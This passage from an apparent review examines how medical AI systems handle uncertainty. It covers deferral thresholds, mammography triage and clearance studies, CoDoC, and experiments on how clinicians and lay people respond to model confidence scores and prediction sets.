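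Scoring these tests is difficult too. An exam option such as "There is not enough information to answer this question" is itself a clue that information may be missing. With open answers, a judge has to decide whether the model was cautious enough. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that how safe a model appeared depended on whether the judge was a person or another model from the same provider.

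### From exam questions to consultations

Exam questions supply the relevant findings and include the right answer among the options, but in a consultation the doctor has to find out what to ask. *KlinikeBench* (2026) is closer to a consultation. In its 333 interactive tasks, a model must ask the necessary questions and order the right tests as well as reach a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, but they met every requirement in only 29.4% and 28.8%. They asked 89.9% and 84.4% of the required questions and fell short mainly on required actions such as tests, completing fewer than half. A correct diagnosis can therefore rest on an incomplete assessment, and a confidence score for the diagnosis alone won't show that.

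Models also differ in whether they ask questions. *PSEBench* (2026) gave them reports of patient-safety incidents with a fact missing. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models typically asked one question, while models specialised for medicine almost never asked any. The task was sorting incident reports, so the result may not apply to diagnosis.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more finding and deferring to a clinician. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the findings revealed, which made 200 situations. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. Qwen asked for another finding in half of the cases where it already had them all. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when it had 75% of the findings. The comparison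 may understate what GPT can do, because the researchers had switched off its reasoning.

They also tested Qwen in a simpler arrangement that allowed only a diagnosis or an abstention. Adding the options to ask and defer reduced its wrong diagnoses from 32 to 30, but also reduced its correct ones from 105 to 78. When Qwen asked for a finding, the one it chose led to a correct diagnosis 44% of the time, compared with 38% for a random finding, a difference that chance could explain. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after a finding it had chosen, but those diagnoses were no more accurate (65% were correct, compared with 67% after a random finding).

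## Deciding when to act, test further or refer

A system that can defer still needs a rule for when to do so, and that rule depends on what mistakes cost. The simplest rule has only two actions, treating and not treating. Let F be the harm of treating someone who is healthy (a false positive) and M the harm of leaving someone who is ill untreated (a false negative). For a patient with risk *p*, treating costs (1 − *p*)F on average and not treating costs *p*M. The two are equal when

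*p* = F / (F + M).

The usual 10% threshold for referring a woman with an ovarian tumour implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

Developers often choose a threshold without stating how harmful they consider each kind of error. Mali and colleagues set the threshold for their liver-metastasis model at 0.44 using Youden's index, which picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. In a group like their test patients, 410 with metastases and 520 without, this amounts to treating a missed case as only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few cancer specialists would choose.

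### Adding a human reading

Suppose a breast screening programme can clear a mammogram automatically, ask a radiologist to read it, or recall the woman for further tests without a reading. We assign a loss of 1 to a reading, 100 to a missed cancer and 10 to a needless recall, and assume for now that the radiologist is always right.

| Action | Average cost at risk *p* | At 0.5% | At 5% | At 95% |
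|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear automatically | 100*p* | 0.5 | 5 | 95 |
| Ask a radiologist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall without a reading | 10(1 − *p*) | 9.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Automatic clearance has the lowest expected loss when the risk is below 1%, recall when it is above 90%, and a radiologist's reading when it is in between. Without a radiologist, the programme would switch from clearing patients to recalling them at a risk of about 9%. If a reading added more than about 9 units of loss, it would never be the best option.

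A real programme would place a much higher value on avoiding a missed cancer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that radiologists in the German screening programme found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. At least two radiologists read each mammogram, which makes about 320 readings for each cancer found. The programme is therefore worthwhile only if finding a cancer is worth at least 320 readings. If it were worth only 100, it would be better to clear every woman without reading her mammogram.

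The rule also depends on very low stated risks being accurate. Suppose the software clears 1,000 mammograms that it gives a 0.5% risk of cancer. If that risk is right, it should miss 5 cancers, which counts as 500 units, and save 1,000 readings. If the true rate is 2%, it misses 20 cancers, which counts as 2,000 units, and reading all the mammograms would have been better. An error of 1.5 percentage points would hardly be visible on a reliability diagram. A small test could miss it too, because 200 patients with a true rate of 2% will include at most one cancer about 9% of the time.

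### Error against the share of patients answered

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a set threshold. Kompa and colleagues describe two ways to set the threshold. A developer can specify the highest acceptable error rate or assign a penalty to abstaining. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for abstaining, a calibrated model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than α. With α at 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure. For a yes/no question, the model should never abstain if α is above 0.5, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

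To see what a limit achieves, an evaluator sorts the test patients from most to least confident prediction and calculates the error rate as the model answers more of them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| Share answered | Patients | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 800 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

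Plotting these figures gives an error-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of patients for whom the model gives an answer, not the coverage of a prediction interval. If the confidence measure were useless, the error rate would be about 10% in every row.

Accuracy on the answered cases makes a model look better than it is. Suppose the developer reports the 3.3% error rate, and doctors are wrong about 7.8% of all 1,000 patients. The model's error rate seems to be less than half the doctors'. But the doctors might have made 18 of their 78 errors on the 600 patients the model answered and 60 on the other 400. Their error rate on those 600 would then be 3%, slightly lower than the model's. If the model handled those 600 patients and doctors handled the rest, there would be 80 errors, two more than doctors make alone, though doctors would have 600 fewer patients to assess.

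Mali and colleagues' networks had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 in the fifth of patients on whom they disagreed most, where guessing would give 0.50, and 0.86 in the rest. The 95% interval for the first group was narrow, at 0.50 to 0.53, which suggests that the model gave nearly all of these patients the same answer. The AUROC for these patients was still 0.74, so the scores contained some information that was lost when a single cutoff was applied.

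*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports a similar trade-off for automatic clearance in Norwegian screening data. Software scored 122,969 old examinations from 1 to 10. Radiologists had originally found cancer in 0.61% of them. Automatically clearing examinations scored 1 to 5 would have halved the radiologists' reading and lowered the detection rate to 0.60%. Clearing those scored 1 to 9 would have lowered it to 0.53%, a loss of about 80 cancers per 100,000 examinations.

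### Fixing the threshold before the test

If a developer tries many limits on the test patients and reports the best one, the result will be partly luck. To avoid this, the developer can choose the limit on one group of patients, freeze it, and then measure both the error rate and the share of cases answered on another group. No patient should have images in both groups.

The developers of the software in the German study used older data to set limits that would tag 60% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. In use, the software tagged 56.7% and 1.5%. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the software's developer chose a threshold using 10,000 cases at each of two centres. The researchers then excluded every examination of the women in those cases before selecting the test data.

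A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong for a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), without influence on care. The data from these sites differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

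Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, show the drawback of a stricter limit. Before radiotherapy, clinicians outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan. In online adaptive radiotherapy, they revise the outlines while the patient lies on the treatment table, so they have little time to check them. The researchers trained a network on scans from 249 men with prostate cancer to label each outlined slice "acceptable" or "revision required". They ran the network 30 times per slice with dropout, which took about 13 milliseconds, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average probability.

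Using 31 more patients, the team found the uncertainty limit for each organ below which the network caught 98% of faulty outlines. For the prostate, the target of the treatment, it also found a limit that caught all of them. It then applied the limits to a final 31 patients:

| Prostate outlines | 98% limit | 100% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy allowed | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Certainty needed for an automatic decision | about 67% | about 98.5% |
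| Slices sent to a clinician | 3.2% | 33.9% |
| Faulty outlines caught among the rest | 98.6% | 100% |

Catching the last few faults required ten times as many manual checks. In *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) distinguish uses that can tolerate some errors from those that can tolerate none, and Yan and colleagues treat the prostate as close to the second kind. But a perfect score on a small test doesn't prove the miss rate is zero. If about 200 of the automatically judged slices were faulty, a method that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of up to 1.5%. The rate could be even higher because slices from the same patient resemble one another.

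This was a retrospective test with artificial faults. A program enlarged, shrank, shifted or roughened approved outlines by up to about 6 mm, and half of the test slices were faulty. If only 5% of slices were faulty in practice, about three-quarters of the network's "revision required" labels for the prostate would be false alarms.

### Letting software read some mammograms alone

In a retrospective study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed that software should classify the mammograms it can predict with high confidence and refer the rest to radiologists. Four later studies with very different designs tested related arrangements.

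*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a simulation on 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht in the Netherlands. Verboom and colleagues set thresholds using half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software cleared or recalled a woman on its own only when its uncertainty was low. Otherwise, the simulation used the original decision by two radiologists.

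PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, took place during routine screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. The software tagged some mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read every mammogram. If a radiologist found nothing on a mammogram that the software had scored as highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and marked the area.

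In a 2026 trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues screened 31,301 women with a system that cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist and sent the others to two readers with software support, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial as paired, meaning the same examinations also went through standard double reading.

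Only MASAI, in Sweden, assigned women at random. The software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* about 90% had only one reader.

| Study | Design | Cancers found per 1,000, with software and without | Recalls per 1,000, with software and without | Change in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
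| Utrecht | Retrospective simulation | 6.6 and 6.7 | 23.6 and 23.9 | −38% |
| PRAIM | Observational, in routine care | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 | Not measured |
| Córdoba | Prospective, paired | 7.3 and 6.3 | 55 and 48 | −63.6% |
| MASAI | Randomised, in routine care | 6.1 and 5.1 | 22 and 20 | −44.3% |

In the Utrecht simulation, the software's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations. Its AUROC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the others. Its sensitivity on the certain predictions was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The similar totals in the table therefore come from a system in which radiologists still read most of the examinations.

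In PRAIM, warnings that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but the size of the overall benefit depends on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the software's viewer for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to their usual one for the rest, so the comparison group contained more suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues therefore had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted cases by how likely those radiologists were to use the software. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%.

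More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

Although radiologists read every mammogram, the study helps estimate what would happen if software cleared some automatically. Among the 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal in the software group, radiologists found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. Clearing these mammograms unread would have avoided about 310,000 readings, or roughly 15,500 for each cancer missed. In the programme as a whole, it takes 320 readings to find a cancer.

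Radiologists may have looked less carefully at mammograms that the software tagged as normal. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms with the same tag, nearly twice the rate. At that rate, clearing the 154,891 mammograms would have missed 36 cancers instead of 20, which is still only one per 8,600 readings. These figures make clearance seem like a good use of radiologists' time. But the researchers worked out this scenario after the fact, and a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the study.

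The Córdoba trial is a more direct test of clearance, although women in its paired design were still protected by the usual readings. Per 1,000 women, the new system found one more cancer and made about six more needless recalls. Recalls also take up radiologists' time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add more work than replacing one of two readers would save. The increase in Córdoba was much smaller, at 0.7 percentage points.

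*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review of studies published up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports software as a second reader and as a way to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The Córdoba results came later and strengthen the case for clearing low-risk mammograms. A programme that wants radiologists to stop reading these mammograms altogether still needs to know how many of the women it clears develop cancer before their next screening.

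### High risk and high uncertainty

Referring patients whose predictions are uncertain will not necessarily identify those at highest risk. In the Utrecht data, 9.8 of every 1,000 examinations with a certain prediction from the software showed cancer, compared with 8.6 of every 1,000 with an uncertain one. A woman whose mammogram clearly shows a tumour needs a biopsy soon, and a second opinion on the image would only delay it.

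| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | No action | Repeat the measurement or ask for a reading |
| High risk | Treat or recall | Urgent review |

An American clinic used software to act on high risk alone. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*, a study published in May 2026 used a model called Mirai, which classed 525 of more than 4,100 women as high risk. Staff had set the threshold on 114,000 archived mammograms so that the number of high-risk cases would not overwhelm the clinic. The high-risk women had their mammograms read immediately and any further imaging the same day. Among those who had cancer, the average time to biopsy fell from more than two months to under ten days. An uncertainty flag could not have produced this result, because it would have put a clear tumour and a clearly healthy breast in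 the same category.

For a yes/no question, entropy treats a risk of 1% and a risk of 99% as equally certain. An entropy limit of 0.08 would therefore refer everyone with a risk between 1% and 99%, although in the screening example a reading was worthwhile only between 1% and 90%. Developers can avoid this by setting separate limits for low and high risk, and another for a measure such as disagreement between networks. They also have to decide what happens to patients who get no prediction, such as those the sepsis model COMPOSER labels indeterminate, because staff may treat them as low risk.

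### When the clinician is also fallible

Referral is worth less when the person receiving the case is often wrong. The screening calculation assumed a perfect radiologist. If the radiologist instead finds 63% of cancers and needlessly recalls 7% of healthy women, then with the same costs a reading costs 1 + 37*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) on average. Automatic clearance then has the lower average cost up to a risk of 2.7%, rather than 1%.

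CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, takes clinicians' errors into account. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published the following year. CoDoC works with any finished diagnostic model, because all it needs from the model is a score. To train it, a hospital needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis for each past patient.

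CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. A setting determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity in that comparison. Few cases at any one score are cancers, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many limits would fit the past cases equally well, and some would work badly on new patients.

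Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

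When set for specificity, CoDoC did slightly better than double reading on both measures, and deferral saved about 1.4 readings per woman. The version set for sensitivity is harder to judge. For every 1,000 women, it would find about 0.5 more cancers than double reading and raise about 10 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. The researchers count its specificity as no worse than double reading's because they allow a difference of up to 5 percentage points. In a screening programme, a 5-point difference would mean about 49 more false alarms per 1,000 women.

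The team also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh with five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have improved accuracy significantly. Deferral can improve accuracy only if clinicians are right more often than the model at some scores and less often at others.

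All of these results are retrospective simulations. CoDoC "deferred" a case by using the decision radiologists had made years earlier, when they were reading every mammogram and not only the difficult ones. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical. Some of the tests were also small. In one American dataset, CoDoC raised sensitivity from the model's 86.7% to 96.7%, but the test set had only about 30 cancers, so the difference was three women.

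Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to a system that learns when to defer. For fluid around the lungs, the system reached the same accuracy score while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at detecting early scarring of the liver. Combining them reduced the number of cases that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

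### Who gets referred

A single uncertainty limit can refer some groups of patients much more often than others. RSNA reports that younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result in the Utrecht study. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so the uncertainty was probably justified. These women would have been no worse off, because they would have had the usual double reading. But if referral meant waiting weeks for a specialist, the same limit would delay their diagnosis more often than other women's.

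Patients who are rare in the training data face a similar problem. Suppose a model is wrong for 4% of 900 patients from a well-represented group and 20% of 100 patients from an under-represented one, an overall error rate of 5.6%. If it makes no predictions for the smaller group, the error rate falls to 4% and 90% of patients still get a prediction. The error-coverage curve looks good, but the model is useless for the smaller group. In the study of chemotherapy patients by Fanconi and colleagues, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients, so applying a single uncertainty limit would have meant referring more of them.

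A model may also be overconfident about patients unlike those in its training data, so it refers too few of them and makes more errors in the predictions it gives for the rest. An evaluator therefore needs to know, for each group, what share of patients the model referred, how often it was wrong about the others, how long referred patients waited, and what clinicians found. Requiring equal referral rates would not solve the problem, since it could force the model to make predictions for patients it often gets wrong. Collecting more data from the under-represented group is a better remedy, and shortening the wait after referral helps in the meantime.

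Some patients never receive an estimate from the software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, the software's exclusion criteria ruled out 1,260 mammograms, or 10.4% of those it received. A coding error had already kept another 4,992 from reaching it. As a result, the software assessed fewer than two-thirds of the eligible women. The women affected by the coding error were similar to the others in age, recall rate and cancer rate. Exclusion criteria do not remove women at random, so a hospital should make the same comparison for those they exclude.

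## How clinicians use a stated uncertainty

Referring a doubtful case to a clinician helps only if the clinician improves on the model's answer. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 100 patients. A clinician who reviews every answer corrects 60% of the wrong ones but also changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. That removes 6 errors and adds 9, so 13 patients now have a wrong answer. In general, if the model's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, review reduces errors only when

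*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

If 10% of the answers are wrong, review reduces errors only when the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If 2% are wrong, that threshold rises to 49 times.

An uncertainty estimate can make the same clinician more useful. Suppose it flags 20 of the 100 patients, including 5 of the 10 with errors. A clinician who reviews only those 20 corrects 3 errors and adds 1.5 on average, so the total falls from 10 to 8.5. This gain depends on the clinician scrutinising the flagged answers and leaving the others alone.

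### What a reviewer needs

Clinicians reviewing a prediction need uncertainty information they can interpret. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. A doctor can't tell from the score alone what to do next. The paper's method also divides the score among the inputs, according to how badly a network reconstructs each input and how much that input matters to the prediction. The entry recording that the man smoked contributed 0.48, more than half of the total. An oncologist who saw this breakdown replied that they needed to know how much he smoked, which a doctor can ask the patient.

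Many systems do not state how uncertain their predictions are. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

The reviewer also needs evidence that the model did not have. A cuff reading provides this for the wearable sensor's estimate of 146 mmHg, but a second look at the pulse signal adds little. Doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of software that sorts chest X-rays, gained confidence in the software's results when these matched their own readings. But the doctor and the software can agree because they made the same error, and a doctor who looks at the software's answer first no longer has an independent reading to compare with it.

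Time is short in online adaptive radiotherapy, and the stricter limit that Yan and colleagues tested would give clinicians ten times as many prostate slices to check. Clinicians can also lack the authority to overrule the software in practice, even when they formally have it. If a hospital requires a written reason for departing from the software's advice but not for following it, following it is easier, whatever the stated uncertainty.

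Clinicians often get no feedback on the advice they accept. If a reader clears a woman's mammogram, she has no biopsy, so the reader may not learn for years that she had cancer. Even prompt feedback may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes that contradicted the software's suggestions. The task was simpler than clinical practice, since the physicians only chose whether to give a treatment. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the software, and suspect the physicians assumed it was free of errors.

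Oversight may also become harder as a hospital automates more. Toma and Yusupov warn that if software takes the routine cases, clinicians will be left with the most difficult ones and lose the practice that maintains their skills. This is their perspective, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to let clinicians keep reading some easy cases.

### Experiments with confidence scores

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments, in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Each physician saw 12 cases, and the model was right in about 79% of them. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the model's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

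Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest, about 26 points, with the prediction and confidence alone, and smallest, about 18 points, with the written explanation, though chance could explain that difference. No group saw predictions without confidence scores, so the experiment can't show what the scores contributed.

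Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to their expertise. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, yet their score stays the same.

The researchers' measure of deference has a similar weakness. It counts physicians as deferential if they were wrong on every case the model got wrong. Each physician saw only two or three such cases, so a physician who ignored the model completely and was right 11.5% of the time would be labeled deferential about three times in four.

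The harm from wrong advice was clearer among 623 lay people who tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. On their own, they were correct about 70% of the time. A prediction with a confidence score raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when the model was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when the model was wrong. With a written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1 points.

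In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed breast ultrasound images to 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, with suggestions from a model that was 81% accurate. Each clinician first saw the suggestions alone and later saw them with the model's probabilities. When the top probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted the suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer. Higher probabilities did not significantly change any of these.

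Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores caused overreliance, but their figures don't establish this. They report that accuracy fell by a statistically significant 1.5 percentage points with high scores and by a non-significant 8.7 points with low ones. Their other results imply that they measured the two effects about equally precisely, so the larger fall should have been the significant one. Either the two effects or the two p-values were probably swapped. If the p-values were swapped, the significant fall was on images the model was unsure about, which were probably harder. If the effects were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the model was confident, which would be serious overreliance.

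In a much smaller test, Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine blood-cell images, each with the model's prediction and uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overconfidence. However, three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the experts had no warning in half of the 30 responses.

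Wang and colleagues then showed the experts which parts of the image caused the uncertainty. This lowered their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but the effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low scores. In four responses, the expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts.

In a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), advice with confidence information improved diagnostic accuracy more than advice without it.

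### Lists of diagnoses

A prediction set gives the clinician several diagnoses to consider. The closest test with clinicians used lists from a language model, without a coverage guarantee. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a model that is now old:

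| Advice | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for the list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

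The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities.

Lists did poorly partly because the model's first diagnosis was right less often in that format. When the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with lists and 94.0% with reasoning. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and radiologists still did better with reasoning in another analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. A hospital should therefore be wary of a ranked list whose first entry is often wrong, but the experiment isn't a reason to reject lists in general.

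The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 16 cases and wrong in 4. On average, radiologists rejected about 1 to 1.5 of the correct diagnoses and almost 3 of the wrong ones. Since they still did worse than the model, they can have replaced at most about half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected with the right one.

The main experiments on conformal sets tested lay people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 paid participants for several classification tasks. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. This may be because a conformal set can be shorter when the model is more certain. The sets did not consistently make people faster, and they could lower accuracy for groups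 in the data on which the model performed poorly. A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues also tested prediction sets only on lay participants, so neither study shows how doctors would use them.

Prediction sets can have the right coverage and still waste a specialist's time. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for abnormal cervical cells with the categories several experts chose for the same images. The sets reliably contained the true category but often also included unlikely ones.

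Even a short prediction set doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use one is not fully defined. If a headache patient's set contains migraine, tension headache and haemorrhage, the doctor doesn't know whether the probability of haemorrhage is 5% or 60%. This matters when the next step is a lumbar puncture, so a display should also show each diagnosis's calibrated probability.

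### Too much reliance and too little

Clinicians can err by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The researchers regard this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, although the cases the software got wrong may also have been harder.

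In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly did not follow the software when it disagreed with them. When their first answer was wrong and the software's was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the software was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569. They therefore gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57. Following the software in all these cases would have produced a net gain of 815.

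Marking advice as uncertain can make this neglect worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research outside medicine in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. The harm is large when a model is underconfident. In Abou-Bakr and colleagues' test on mouth diseases, a doctor who discounted every answer that Claude gave with moderate confidence would have lost 92 correct diagnoses to avoid two errors.

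The same summary reports that people's acceptance of a system depends more on how accurate they have found it than on its stated confidence. A hospital could therefore show clinicians how often past advice with the same score was right for their own patients.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring what clinicians do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave some of the software's advice lower trust ratings than a familiar scoring rule, yet were more likely to agree with the software. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines on MRI scans with and without a display of uncertainty. The display raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither result shows whether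 the physicians found more mistakes, and they may have been faster because they looked less carefully.

Clinicians can also become more confident without any benefit to patients. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became significantly more confident with the AI copilot's help but not significantly more accurate. Senior clinicians checked its output much more actively than juniors did.

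### Ways of showing uncertainty

None of these experiments gave clinicians an interval around a measurement, so the choice of display has to rest largely on what they need to decide. For the reading of 146 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 8 and treatment above 140, the options include:

| Display | Example | Useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | "Uncertain" | Prompting a second look | Hides how uncertain, and about what |
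| Interval | 130 to 162 mmHg | Seeing whether the value could lie below the limit | Does not show how likely that is |
| Probability | 77% chance of being above 140 | Weighing treatment against waiting | Applies to one limit |
| Full curve | A bell curve with 140 marked | Reading off any limit | Takes longer to read |
| Reason | "Weak signal: check the sensor" | Choosing the next step | Does not measure the risk |

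A probability and a reason would suit most quick decisions, with the curve available on request. De Jong and colleagues describe another way to express the reason, by distinguishing a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. They think clinicians may find this easier to interpret than aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It is also closer to how a doctor might explain a difficult case to a colleague.

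Developers also have to choose when the clinician sees the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend asking for the clinician's own diagnosis first, to limit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. In their experiment, the order made no difference to final accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis but late ones hardly helped. Asking for the clinician's diagnosis first is still sensible when an initial reading takes seconds, because it leaves a record of an independent opinion. In an emergency, it could delay an urgent warning.

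For patients, Riley and colleagues extend the "in a group of 100" wording to a range. For example, a clinician could tell a woman in the breast cancer study with a predicted risk of 80% that between about 78 and 100 of every 100 people with the same estimate will have a recurrence within five years. This expresses the uncertainty as numbers of people instead of adding a second percentage to qualify the first.

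A stated uncertainty is useful only if the prediction is calibrated. In the breast cancer study, people with a predicted risk of 20% actually had a recurrence rate between about 25% and 45%. Because 20% falls outside that range, showing a patient both would be confusing, so the developer needs to correct the model before a doctor shows either figure. A review by Politi and colleagues, cited by Riley and colleagues, found that people's responses to uncertainty depend on their character and values and on how the doctor presents it.

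Patients who use diagnostic software without a doctor need more protection. Xu and colleagues suggest showing them how uncertain and fallible the model is in each case. But the lay people in their experiment saw a confidence score and still followed wrong advice, so a score alone is not enough. Advising them to have a doctor examine any changing mole would be safer.

### Uncertainty without a number

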